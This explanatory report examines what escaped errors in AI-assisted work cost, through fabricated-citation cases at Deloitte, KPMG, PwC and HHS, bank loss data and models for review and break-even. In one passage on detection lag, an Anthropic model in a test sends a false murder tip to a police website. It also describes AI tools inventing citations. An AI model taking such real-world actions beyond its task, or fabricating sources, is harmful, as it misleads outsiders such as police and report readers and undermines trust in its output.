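That second report was a plan for staffing the health service in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which was short of nurses and doctors. It ran to 526 pages and cost just under C$1.6 million (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The government released it in May 2025. On 22 November, a local news outlet, The Independent, revealed that at least four of the papers the report cited did not exist.

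Some of these papers listed real researchers as authors. Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing, said that one naming her did not exist, and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Deloitte attributed another to the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, whose owner confirmed that the journal had never published it. An email to a listed author or a search of the journal would have exposed either fabrication.

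Deloitte Canada replied that it "firmly stands behind" its recommendations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. It said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of citations, which it would correct. However, the false papers supported claims about virtual care and about paying staff to join or stay, and Paoli reports that Deloitte drew on made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. Someone would have to redo those analyses without the false papers to find out whether the conclusions hold.

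The province asked Deloitte to review the whole report, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. An outside reviewer would have been more convincing, because Deloitte has an interest in finding that its conclusions still stand.

The health department also stands by the work. Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, quotes the department's argument that the long-term value lies in a model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations did not affect. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the advice on recruitment payments is sound.

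A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator, which opened an investigation. According to Brake, the regulator decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction, because the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and the regulator oversees only the accounting firm, Deloitte LLP. The affair also led the province to change its policy on disclosing AI use in procurement.

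Deloitte did not answer The Independent's questions about a refund. Even if it repaid nothing, the government still bore the cost of the time officials spent on the complaint, the press and the new policy. Bruce argued in his complaint that every extra hour of government work could count as damages (The Independent, *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*). An account of this incident would need to include those hours and a list of the staffing decisions that relied on the affected pages.

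### When a wrong reference means a wrong conclusion

A false reference shows that nobody checked that source properly, but the claim it supports may still be true. GPTZero's investigation of a KPMG report on AI and customer service makes it possible to compare the two kinds of error. The report had 45 citations, 12 of them too vague to match to a source. For the other 33, GPTZero judged both whether the reference was accurate and whether the most likely source supported KPMG's claim. Its verdicts add up as follows:

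| Reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong in some part (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Of the 28 flawed references, 11 still led to a source that backed the claim, while only one of the five accurate references did. The numbers are small, GPTZero has a product to sell, and one of the accurate references seems merely to have been attached to the wrong paragraph. But a reviewer who checked only whether the references were accurate would have rejected some supported claims and passed some unsupported ones. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

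GPTZero classed only four citations as fabricated across four reports by PwC Middle East. But one report said that four national governments used a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, and none of the sources it cited mentioned the product. Some were just government home pages. The Decoder reported that PwC told the Financial Times it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". Replacing citations would not correct the report if the governments never used the product.

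Sometimes a conclusion depends entirely on its references. In June 2026 the US health department, HHS, began requiring programmes funded by its teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", citing seven articles in support. A lawyer for local governments and health groups that sued over the rules looked up each one. Two of the articles did not exist, and three had never appeared in the journals named, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Real articles with similar titles did not support the claims either. One was about infections in adults with multiple partners, though HHS had cited it on adolescents' sexual decisions.

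By law, three-quarters of the grant money must go to programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. HHS therefore needed evidence, and without the false citations it had very little. In August a federal judge temporarily blocked the rules. He called such citations a hallmark of AI, but nobody has confirmed that HHS used AI.

HealthDay (2026) reports that HHS had already cut tens of millions of dollars in grants before the lawsuit. The cost of the false citations would include cancelled classes, wasted preparation and legal work, counting only the part of these losses that would not have happened without the citations. The grant total should not be counted as the cost, because HHS might have cut the grants anyway and the money it withheld is still available for something else.

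Many cases will fall between these extremes. When HHS corrected its 2025 report on children's health, it replaced false citations with real sources that supported its findings and reworded some of the findings, according to PolitiFact's *MAHA report AI fake citations*. This is somewhat reassuring, but a writer who starts with a conclusion can often find a paper that supports it. Bruce made the same objection to Deloitte's use of AI for citations, calling it a backwards way to do research. A fairer test is to give the question to someone who hasn't seen the original answer and compare the two answers.

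### What a few exposed reports can show

The cases with good dates give some idea of how long it takes to discover errors. The dates for KPMG come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

| Document | Released | Errors made public | Detection lag | Who found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | 4 July 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 7 weeks | An academic in the field |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | 22 November 2025 | About 6 months | A news outlet |
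| KPMG | 28 October 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 7½ months | A seller of checking software |
| HHS grant notices | June 2026 | By 19 August 2026 | Under 12 weeks | Lawyers suing HHS |

In all four cases, outsiders found the errors after the authors, and any client, had missed them. The typical lag before discovery is probably longer than the table suggests, because the table can't include reports whose errors haven't been found yet.

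Like Charlotin's list of court decisions, these cases can't show how common the errors are. All four documents were public, but many consulting reports go only to the client, so academics and journalists can't read them. The cases also don't show which firm is worst, because a firm that publishes more gives outsiders more to check.

It can be unclear whether AI made a particular error. EY's report cited a McKinsey study that doesn't exist, but a financial technology blog had cited the same study six months earlier, so a person could have copied the reference from there.

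The firms could count the errors themselves, but they may not be doing so. In June 2025 the UK's accounting regulator warned that the four largest firms were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). A firm could estimate the error rate in its consulting reports through a blind audit of those it has released, as long as the audit included private reports.

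## Putting a price on an escaped error

The consulting cases were expensive partly because they became public. Most escaped errors never do, and many cost nothing because no client ever acts on them. To price the average escaped error, an organisation has to include the harmless ones as well as the disasters:

1. List everything that could follow from the error.
2. Write down who bears each consequence.
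3. Estimate how likely each consequence is and what it would cost.
4. Combine the estimates into a distribution of costs per error, and keep the distribution alongside the average.

| Consequence | What to count | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Staff time to trace the error, reissue the work and check similar work | The organisation |
| Compensation | Refunds, settlements and free work | The organisation or its insurer |
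| Penalties | Fines and court sanctions | The organisation, sometimes the client |
| Delay | The time that other jobs wait while staff make repairs | Whoever is next in the queue |
| Wrong decisions | The gap between how the client's decision turned out and how a sound one would have | The client |
| Harm to outsiders | Losses to people who never ordered the work | Patients, customers, opponents or taxpayers |

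Compensation, like Deloitte's refund, moves a loss from one party to another. Suppose a client of the invented firm misses a tax deadline because of a faulty memorandum and loses $120,000. The firm spends $20,000 on lawyers and $10,000 of staff time, so the total loss is $150,000. If the firm compensates the client in full, it bears the whole loss. If it pays half, it bears $90,000 and the client $60,000, but the total is still $150,000.

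The probabilities are harder to estimate than the amounts. The firm can ask what clients did with the 12 faulty AI-assisted memoranda that its auditors found. But if only one escaped error in a hundred leads to a large claim, there is an 89% chance that none of the 12 will. The firm also has to correct the errors it finds, which may prevent the losses it wants to measure. It can learn from follow-up how often errors are harmless or cheap. To estimate how often they are expensive, it will need its claims history, its insurer's records and the judgement of people who have handled such claims.

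### The invented firm's distribution

Suppose the firm concludes that 90% of its escaped errors cost nothing, 9% cost $2,000 and 1% cost $150,000. It releases about 500 faulty memoranda a year:

| Outcome | Share of escaped errors | Cost of each | Expected number a year | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 90% | $0 | 450 | $0 |
| Small correction | 9% | $2,000 | 45 | $90,000 |
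| Large claim | 1% | $150,000 | 5 | $750,000 |
| All | 100% | $1,680 on average | 500 | $840,000 |

The typical escaped error costs nothing, but the mean is $1,680, and five large claims make up 89% of the $840,000 total. That total covers all the escaped errors, including those that would have escaped if people had drafted the memoranda without AI.

The estimate depends mostly on the 1% share of large claims. If the true share is 0.5%, the yearly cost is $465,000, and if it is 2%, $1.59 million. Doubling the share of small corrections would add only $90,000. The firm should therefore spend most of its effort estimating how often an error leads to a large claim and how large the claim is.

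### Why a few quiet years prove little

The firm expects five large claims a year, but it won't get exactly five every year. If claims arise independently, the chance of n claims in a year is about:

e⁻⁵ × 5ⁿ / n!

In about 98 years out of 100, the firm would have between 1 and 10 claims. With the usual 45 small corrections, a year with one claim costs $240,000 and a year with ten costs $1.59 million. About one year in eight has two claims or fewer. A manager who changed the review process just before such a year might think the change had worked.

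Claims are often not independent, since several may come from one faulty template. If large claims always came in groups of five with a common cause, the average would still be five a year, but 37% of years would have no claims and 26% would have at least ten.

Past losses are also a poor guide to errors that are rarer and more expensive than any so far. Suppose one escaped error in 10,000 costs $10 million. That adds $1,000 to the mean severity and $500,000 to the expected yearly cost. The firm would have such a loss about once in twenty years, so it would have a 78% chance of having none in five years. The mean calculated from its records would then be around $1,680, while the true mean was $2,680.

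Even without these disasters, the firm would need the final costs of about 30,000 escaped errors, or sixty years' worth, to estimate its mean severity to within 10% with 95% confidence. It makes more sense to report a range and show how the total changes with the assumptions about large claims.

Losses may also be low in the first years after a firm adopts AI because many claims have yet to arrive. Suppose a fifth of large claims arrive in the same year as the memorandum and the rest over the following three years. In its first year with AI, the firm would expect one claim instead of five, and would have a 37% chance of none. It could estimate the eventual total as insurers do, by dividing the number of claims so far by the share that normally arrive by then. But that share has to come from older work, and clients may take more or less time to discover AI errors.

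### How detection lag raises the cost

The longer an error goes undiscovered, the more time people have to rely on it. It can also become harder to repair, because staff forget the job or leave, and the deadline for an appeal or an amended tax return may pass. If the error came from a template or a faulty instruction to the AI tool, new copies keep going out. If the firm uses a faulty template for eight memoranda a week, it will have produced eight faulty ones if somebody notices after one week, and 80 if somebody notices after ten.

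A long lag is not always expensive, however. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, filling in a form as though it might have information about the case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks and performed them on randomly chosen web pages.

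The tip was dated 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The detection lag was 72 days, and reporting took another nine. The police had not noticed the tip themselves and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The false tip seems to have done little harm, because the website's records listed it as spam and it never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the incidents of this kind that the company has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Most of the known costs came from the response. Police staff searched the tip records and met the company, while Anthropic shut down the test and turned off internet access for all its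 internal testing of Claude. Neither the police nor Anthropic has published what that work cost. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have followed a false lead for weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew.

The cost of an error depends on whether someone finds it before anyone relies on it. A wrong dose can harm a patient within an hour, while a faulty memo may do no damage for years. An organisation should record when the recipient first acted on the work and when the error was found. It should separately record how long it took to tell the people affected, because it has much more control over that delay.

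### Does an error cost ten times more at each stage?

A popular rule of thumb is that an error costs ten times as much to fix at each later stage, for example $1 in drafting, $10 in review and $100 after release. Much of the support for it comes from software. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili gave a multiplier that depends on the system. They wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during the early design work, but closer to 5 times as much for small, non-critical systems.

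*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014 and found that resolving an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort. The teams followed a disciplined development method, which may have kept the effort of late repairs low. The study measured developers' effort, not the harm that faults did to users, so it doesn't show that escaped errors do little harm.

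The invented firm's figures fit the rule only on average. Repairing an error in a draft takes about ten minutes, or $17 of staff time, and the average escaped error costs about 100 times that. But nine in ten escaped errors cost nothing, and one in a hundred costs about 9,000 times as much as the repair. A firm that multiplied its repair costs by 100 would get the right mean only by luck, and would not know the spread.

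### What rework costs everyone else in the queue

An escaped error can also delay people whose own work was fine, because the staff who repair it can't get on with the next job. Bartolucci and Vivo give a formula for this delay. If tasks arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, and one team handles them in turn, the average wait before the team starts a task is:

average wait = λ × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − λ × E[T]))

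T is the staff time a task needs, including review and any later rework. E[T] is its average, and E[T²] is the average of its square, which rare long repairs push up. The term in brackets is the share of time the team is free, so waits grow rapidly as the team approaches full capacity.

In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, every task needs half an hour of review, and 15% come back for repairs that average about two hours and twenty minutes. The average task then takes 51 minutes, so AI saves nine minutes of staff time. E[T²], however, rises from 1.10 to about 1.63. Putting these values into the formula gives the following waits:

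| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | About 1 hour 45 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

At 0.5 tasks an hour, the extra wait cancels out the nine minutes saved, so a task takes about 93 minutes from arrival to completion with or without AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the team working by hand is so close to its limit that the time saved matters more than the occasional long repair, and AI shortens the wait.

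An organisation could price the delay by multiplying the number of tasks by the extra wait per task and the cost of an hour's waiting. Nine more minutes probably cost nothing for a memo due next week but could be expensive in an emergency department.

AI can also help a team that gets work faster than it can finish it. If 1.1 tasks arrive every hour and each takes an hour by hand, the backlog grows without limit. In the same example, the team would have to use AI on at least 61% of its tasks to prevent that. AI helps here only because review plus the average rework takes less time than doing the task by hand. If another department or the client does the rework, the team's records will leave it out, and AI will seem to have created more capacity than it has.

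Congestion can increase the number of errors as well as the delay. In the model, a reviewer first judges how likely a draft is to be wrong, and checks it only if that risk is above a threshold:

threshold = θ / (κ × K)

Here θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other tasks, κ is the speed at which checking finds errors, and K is the cost of an escaped error. This is close to Lijo's rule for when checking is worth the time, except that θ rises with the length of the queue.

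Suppose the invented firm's reviewers take an average of five minutes to find an error, so κ is 12 per hour, and K is the mean severity of $1,680. With no queue, a reviewer's hour costs $100 and the threshold is about 0.5%. If 10% of drafts are faulty and all look equally risky, the best checking time is about 15 minutes. In a busy month, when an hour of review also causes $200 of delay to other work, the threshold rises to 1.5% and the best checking time falls to about nine and a half minutes. The escape rate triples from 0.5% to 1.5%, because reviewers stop when the remaining risk reaches the threshold.

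The firm's actual escape rate of 2.5% is higher than either figure, so by this model its reviewers are checking too little even for a busy month.

Busy periods may also bring riskier work, such as urgent legal filings or unusual end-of-quarter transactions. In a second example, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common but keep the number of tasks the same. The drafts need more checking, so the queue grows and reviewers' time becomes more valuable. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers pass more drafts unread when more of the drafts are wrong. The average wait also more than doubles.

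These results come from a mathematical model, not from observations of real teams. The model assumes that tasks arrive at random and that one team does all the work. Real work often arrives in bursts, which would make the waits longer. The model also assumes that checking changes how many errors escape but not how severe they are. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that careful reviewers may catch the most severe errors first. If so, the mean severity of the invented firm's escaped errors would rise when its reviewers were overloaded, and the firm could not use $1,680 for both quiet and busy months.

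### What bank losses show about the tail

Most organisations have too few records of large losses to estimate the tail of their loss distribution. Large US banks have far more, because they must report individual operational losses to the Federal Reserve. An operational loss is one caused by failed processes, people or systems, or by outside events such as fraud. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) used these confidential records to compare 36 large bank holding companies between 2010 and 2018. Their data contained 259,408 losses of at least $20,000.

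One study measured each bank's investment in AI by the share of its US employees whose job histories, patents or publications showed AI skills. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 24% higher operational losses relative to the bank's assets. For the median bank in the sample, with about $174 billion in assets, that is about $12 million in additional losses per quarter.

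The increase came from three kinds of loss:

- External fraud, including cyberattacks
- Problems with clients, products and business practices, such as mis-selling and breaches of regulations
- System failures and other disruption to business

Mistakes in processing and carrying out transactions are probably the closest match to errors in routine office work. Losses from these mistakes showed no statistically significant link with AI investment.

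Extreme losses were also more common at banks with more AI staff. McLemore and Mihov looked at the largest 10%, 5% and 1% of losses relative to assets. At all three cutoffs, a one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share went with 22% to 30% more of these losses. A few catastrophic events made up a large part of the total cost, as they do in the invented firm's example. The average bank lost $181 million a quarter, but the standard deviation was $645 million, so one quarter's losses are a poor predictor of the next quarter's.

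The banks that invested in AI might have had higher losses for some other reason, so McLemore and Mihov looked at which banks had recruited from universities with strong AI research before commercial demand for AI took off. These banks could later hire AI staff more easily. The part of AI investment predicted by these earlier links was still associated with higher losses. The method is sound only if the links affected losses through AI alone, and McLemore and Mihov checked several alternatives, including general strength in computer science.

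In a separate analysis of timing, losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI staff, and the effect did not last. This pattern would fit temporary problems with introducing new systems. The link between AI staffing and losses was also weaker at banks with stronger risk management, although those data covered only 17 of the 36 banks.

The 24% doesn't measure AI errors, because the study counts AI staff rather than AI outputs and doesn't trace any individual loss to an AI system. Many of the losses are fraud by outsiders, which can happen even when every AI output is correct. The data also end in 2018, before banks could use the generative tools that now draft documents. Multiplying the invented firm's error costs by 1.24 would therefore make no sense.

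The banks' method of recording losses is more useful to other organisations than the 24%. McLemore and Mihov mention two earlier studies that used commercial databases of about 7,300 and 2,426 loss events, built from public information. The samples cover different companies and periods, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but public reports clearly leave out many losses, including some major ones. A firm that wants to understand its own rare, large losses should log every loss above a set amount, with the dates of the error, its discovery and the final payment.

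### Surveys of workplace rework

Several widely quoted estimates of the cost of poor AI work come from asking employees how long they spend dealing with it. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees for *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025). "Workslop" is their name for AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. Forty per cent of respondents had received some in the previous month and estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. From these estimates and respondents' pay, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month for each affected person, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 staff.

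The estimates are based on memory and may not fit together well. At $50 an hour, $186 covers the time spent on about two cases a month. But the affected employees also said that 15.4% of the work they received was of this kind. Both figures can be right only if they receive about a dozen pieces of work a month, which seems low for an office job.

More importantly, the survey covers only poor work that the recipient noticed. A colleague who spots a wrong figure and spends two hours fixing it has stopped the error from leaving the organisation, which quality-cost accounting classes as an internal failure. A colleague who misses the error and sends the figure to a client has no lost time to report, so the estimate leaves out the more expensive case.

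Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, estimates that 37% to 40% of the time AI saves goes on rework. Parekh's *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight* gives the lower figure, for time lost to correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor AI content. At that rate, if a tool saves ten hours of drafting, people keep a little over six.

This percentage can correct a claim about time saved only if the claim leaves out rework. The invented firm's saving of $50 per memorandum is already net of the staff time spent on checking and repair before release. Subtracting 37% for rework would count the same work twice and cut the firm's yearly saving from $1.0 million to $630,000.

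Like a log of caught errors, the rework figure rises when reviewers become more careful and falls when they stop checking. *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* reports that knowledge workers spend 4.3 hours a week fact-checking AI output. That figure rises and falls in the same way, and it doesn't measure the errors that the checks miss.

### The $67.4 billion figure

One number does claim to put a price on AI errors across the whole world. According to many articles, AI hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, cost businesses $67.4 billion in 2024. The articles give different origins for it:

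| Where the figure appears | Whom it credits |
|---|---|
| Spivack | AllAboutAI |
| Four Dots | AllAboutAI |
| Parekh | Four Dots |
| *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* | Spivack |

*The Hidden Cost Crisis* (Spivack, 2025), the earliest dated version of the four, attributed the figure in May 2025 to "comprehensive studies" but cited only AllAboutAI, a website about AI tools. Four Dots credits the same website. The other two credit writers who had copied the number, so a reader who saw all four might think that three separate pieces of research supported it.

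None of the four supports the number with a sample of businesses, a definition of a loss or a calculation. The number has no known method behind it, which makes it unsuitable for a cost estimate.

We also can't test the $67.4 billion total by asking whether it sounds plausible. At the invented firm's mean of $1,680, it would imply about 40 million escaped errors worldwide in a year, and at a tenth of that mean, about 400 million. Either could be right, because nobody has measured how many AI outputs businesses release worldwide, their escape rate or their average severity. Giving the total to the nearest $100 million makes it look much better known than any of the three numbers needed to calculate it.

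Another statistic seems to have changed as it spread. Four Dots, citing Deloitte, reports that 47% of executives use unverified AI content for decisions. *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* reports that 47% of enterprise users have made major decisions based on hallucinated content. If both figures come from the same source, the second version replaced executives with users in general and unverified content with false content. Unverified content may be entirely correct, so supporting the second version would require measuring how much of the content was wrong and whether the decisions depended on the wrong part.

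## Using the figures to decide on deployment

The invented firm's audit put the excess escape rate at 1.25 percentage points, or 250 extra faulty memoranda a year. At a mean severity of $1,680, these memoranda cost $420,000. AI saves $1.0 million in staff time, so on these figures the firm gains $580,000 a year.

The break-even error cost is the saving divided by the number of extra errors:

$1,000,000 / 250 = $4,000

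The firm gains financially from using AI as long as the average extra error costs less than $4,000. Partners can use this threshold without agreeing on the exact severity, the firm's least certain figure. A partner who doubts the $1,680 estimate only has to judge whether the true mean could be above $4,000. That would happen if about 2.5% of escaped errors led to a large claim, instead of 1%.

The $4,000 break-even equals 40 hours of staff time per error. In the consulting experiment with GPT-4, the break-even was only about 48 minutes per error, mainly because the tool added wrong answers at more than ten times the invented firm's rate.

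As Lijo points out, health economists use the same ratio when they calculate the cost of each extra unit of health from a treatment. An organisation needs it only when a tool improves either speed or accuracy but worsens the other. If a tool makes work slower but more accurate, the rule is reversed. For example, a tool that adds three minutes, or $5, to each memorandum and prevents one error in every 200 memoranda costs $1,000 per error prevented, so it is worth using if the average error costs more than that.

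The firm should check the saving as carefully as the errors. Its $1.0 million figure excludes the price of the tool. If the tool costs $100,000 a year, the break-even falls to $3,600. The firm should also measure the time saved instead of asking staff to estimate it, since Lijo notes that the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points.

### How wrong the estimate could be

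At the upper end of the audit's interval, AI adds about 594 errors a year, which cost $998,000 and cancel the saving almost exactly. Severity is uncertain too. The mean is $930 if 0.5% of escaped errors lead to a large claim, and $3,180 if 2% do. Here is the firm's yearly gain or loss for different combinations:

| Extra errors a year | Mean severity $930 | Mean severity $1,680 | Mean severity $3,180 |
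|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +$907,000 | +$832,000 | +$682,000 |
| 250 | +$768,000 | +$580,000 | +$205,000 |
| 594 | +$448,000 | +$2,000 | −$889,000 |

A larger audit may therefore be the best use of any further spending. If the firm audited 2,400 memoranda from each group instead of 600 and found the same rates, the range would narrow to between about 80 and 420 extra errors. At half an hour each, the additional 3,600 checks would cost $180,000.

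Whether the larger audit is worth its cost depends on how likely its result is to change the decision. At a mean severity of $1,680, there is only about a 2% chance that AI adds enough errors to cancel the saving, and even a perfect measurement of the excess would be worth less than $3,000 a year. At $3,180, the chance is about 36%, and a perfect measurement would be worth roughly $134,000 a year. These figures treat every excess rate as equally plausible before the audit. The firm should first ask the people who handle its claims whether the 2% assumed in the $3,180 case is realistic. If they think it is, the larger audit could pay for itself in about two years, provided the tool and the work don't change much in that time.

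### Comparing remedies

The firm could also keep the AI and reduce the errors. It counted only the 250 extra errors when deciding whether to use AI. But the value of a remedy, such as a better check, depends on all 500 errors that escape each year, because it can also catch those that people would have made anyway.

Having a second reader spend ten minutes on every memorandum would take 3,333 hours and cost about $333,000. The 500 errors that the first reader missed cost $840,000, so a second reader would save money only by catching more than about 40% of them.

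That may be hard even for someone who normally finds 75% of errors, as the firm's reviewers do, because the errors that reach the second reader are ones a similar person has already missed. If the two readers' misses were unrelated, the second would catch 375 of the 500.

Suppose 2,000 drafts a year each contain one error, 1,600 of them easy to find and 400 hard. Each reader finds 90% of the easy errors and 15% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. The first reader misses 160 easy errors and 340 hard ones. The second then finds 144 of the easy ones and 51 of the hard ones, which is 195 of the remaining 500, or 39%. This doesn't quite cover the cost of the second reader, even though they are as good as the first.

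Some errors seem to be much harder to find than others. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures taken from another company's accounts, which left a duplicate number in the draft. It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds of error.

Extra time for the first reader might be a better use of money. If the remaining errors are as easy to find as the earlier ones, the reader would catch 63% of them in five more minutes, based on the five-minute average search time in Lijo's model. If most are hard to find, as in the example above, the reader would catch about a third in that time.

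The firm could also limit the second reading to its riskiest work. The third row below supposes that a fifth of the memoranda contain 60% of the escaped errors:

| Remedy | Yearly cost | Net gain if remaining errors are no harder to find | Net gain if most are hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader for every memorandum | $333,000 | +$297,000 | About zero |
| Five more minutes for the first reader | $167,000 | +$364,000 | +$114,000 |
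| Second reader for the riskiest fifth | $67,000 | +$311,000 | +$130,000 |
| Stop using AI | $1,000,000 in lost savings | −$580,000 | −$580,000 |

An AI reviewer can pay for itself by catching far fewer errors because it is cheap, although its false alarms take up staff time. Suppose it costs $1 a memorandum and flags a tenth of the sound ones, and a person needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm. The AI reviewer then costs about $52,500 a year, including staff time, and pays for itself if it catches at least 32 of the 500 errors.

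Before paying for any of these, the firm can try them on the 25 seeded errors that its reviewers missed. A second reader would have to find at least ten. The result is rough because, with so few errors, a reader who finds exactly ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 59%.

### From a demonstration to daily use

Many organisations decide to deploy a tool after seeing it work in a pilot. Ahuja tested how well that predicts performance in use. In his July 2026 study of six kinds of document work, a tool passed the demonstration standard if it got everything right once, on one case. The production standard was much stricter:

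- At least 99% of items had to be correct across all cases and repeated runs.
- The same input had to produce the same output each time.
- At least 95% of the passages that the tool cited had to appear in the source.
- The tool's stated confidence had to be reasonably good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Ahuja tried 72 combinations of task, model and set-up. Of these, 57 passed the demonstration standard and 32 passed the production standard. Most of the 25 that passed only the demonstration standard were not accurate enough for production, but three were accurate enough and failed only because their answers changed from run to run.

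One model got 93% of items right overall but only 32% on a task that involved reconciling account balances. It did about as well as guessing when asked whether the balances matched, so a manager who asked it one such yes-or-no question had about an even chance of seeing it succeed. It gave the correct discrepancy far less often.

In the same study, citations and stated confidence cut the review burden from 100% to 49%, with errors within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 cases. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half, as an organisation would have to do with new work. He could have reported a review burden of 40% if he had chosen the cut-off with hindsight.

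When the tool also checked its own answers, the review burden fell a little further, to 44%, but the tool took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. Errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 cases, which is too close to 17 to show that either set-up was safer.

The study is small, and Ahuja based the production standard on his own view of what a regulated firm needs. When the tools summarised real filings, their stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. Ahuja also discovered that one of his answer keys was wrong, but only because a result looked implausible. An organisation should therefore measure its own review burden before it plans to halve its checking.

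The 1% limit also applies to single items, not whole documents. If a memorandum contained 20 items and each had a 1% chance of being wrong, 18% of memoranda would contain at least one error. To keep that share at its present 2.5%, the invented firm would need a limit of about 0.13% per item, and its reviewers would probably have to check much more than half.

The firm also has little to gain from checking less. Seven minutes of review on every memorandum costs $233,000 a year. Halving the review time would save $117,000 of that, but about 70 more escaped errors a year would cancel the saving.

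### Limits that an average can't set

A tool can pass the break-even test and still expose the firm to a loss that would close it. If one escaped error in 10,000 costs $10 million, the mean severity of $2,680 is still below the break-even point of $4,000, but the firm has about a 5% chance of such a loss each year.

The partners might decide that this chance must stay below 1%. Giving up AI would not be enough, since the 250 errors that escape without it leave a chance of 2.5%. The firm would have to get down to 100 escaped errors a year, or find out which memoranda could cause a loss that large and check those more thoroughly. If there are only 400 of them, two more hours on each would cost $80,000.

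Harm to people outside the firm needs its own limit, because the firm's savings don't compensate them. If the firm wrongly advises an employer in a memorandum that it can reduce its pension payments, the employees lose money and may never learn why, and their losses probably won't appear in the firm's claims history. One possible rule is to use AI for this kind of work only when an audit has shown that it adds no more than a small, stated number of errors.

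Banks face the same problem with borrowers. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software. In the survey, 33% chose lending as the area where AI agents without enough human control pose the greatest risk, and 30% chose debt collection. A borrower already in difficulty may be less able than a corporate client to challenge a mistake.

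The firm also needs a limit on how often one fault can repeat. In August 2012, American Banker recounts, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old program while installing new software. The program made millions of mistaken trades, and Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes. An AI agent that acts without waiting for approval could repeat an error just as quickly, though Knight's program was not generative AI.

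For memoranda, the damage depends on how many faulty copies go out before someone notices. The firm releases about 400 a week. Suppose a faulty template affects a tenth of them, and auditors check 30 random memoranda every week and find 80% of the errors in them. They have a 92% chance of finding the fault in the first week, after about 40 faulty copies have gone out. If the fault affects only one memorandum in a hundred, the chance is 21%, and they will probably take about three weeks to find it.

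This kind of monitoring also helps an organisation switch a model off in time. In a survey reported by American Banker, bankers were asked where they were least prepared, and 34% chose kill switches while 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. These answers don't show how many banks lack either, so they don't support the newspaper's headline that 72% of banks lack kill switches or failure reporting. Sultan Meghji, a former official at the US deposit insurer FDIC, told the newspaper that the harder question is whether a bank would know when to switch a model off. He also recommended slowing or restricting a tool before stopping it, since an abrupt stop can disrupt payments.

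### When review may be dropped

At a mean severity of $1,680, checking costs more than it saves once fewer than about 0.5% of drafts are faulty. The invented firm has faults in 10% of its drafts, so it has no case for dropping review in general. It could be justified in dropping review for a routine type of memorandum, such as a confirmation of filing dates.

The zero-failure rule requires about 600 clean audits to show that the rate is below 0.5%, or 750 if the auditors find only 80% of errors. The audits must be of drafts, because released memoranda have already been through the review that the firm wants to drop. The type of work must also stay within the limits on severe losses, outside harm and repeated faults.

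In one case in Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 briefs without an error, so review had nothing to correct. With 95% confidence, that puts its error rate below 2.1%, under the 4.5% at which checking would have been worth the cost. Having a second model check the drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having that second model write the briefs alone. However, the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 unrelated drafts would be.

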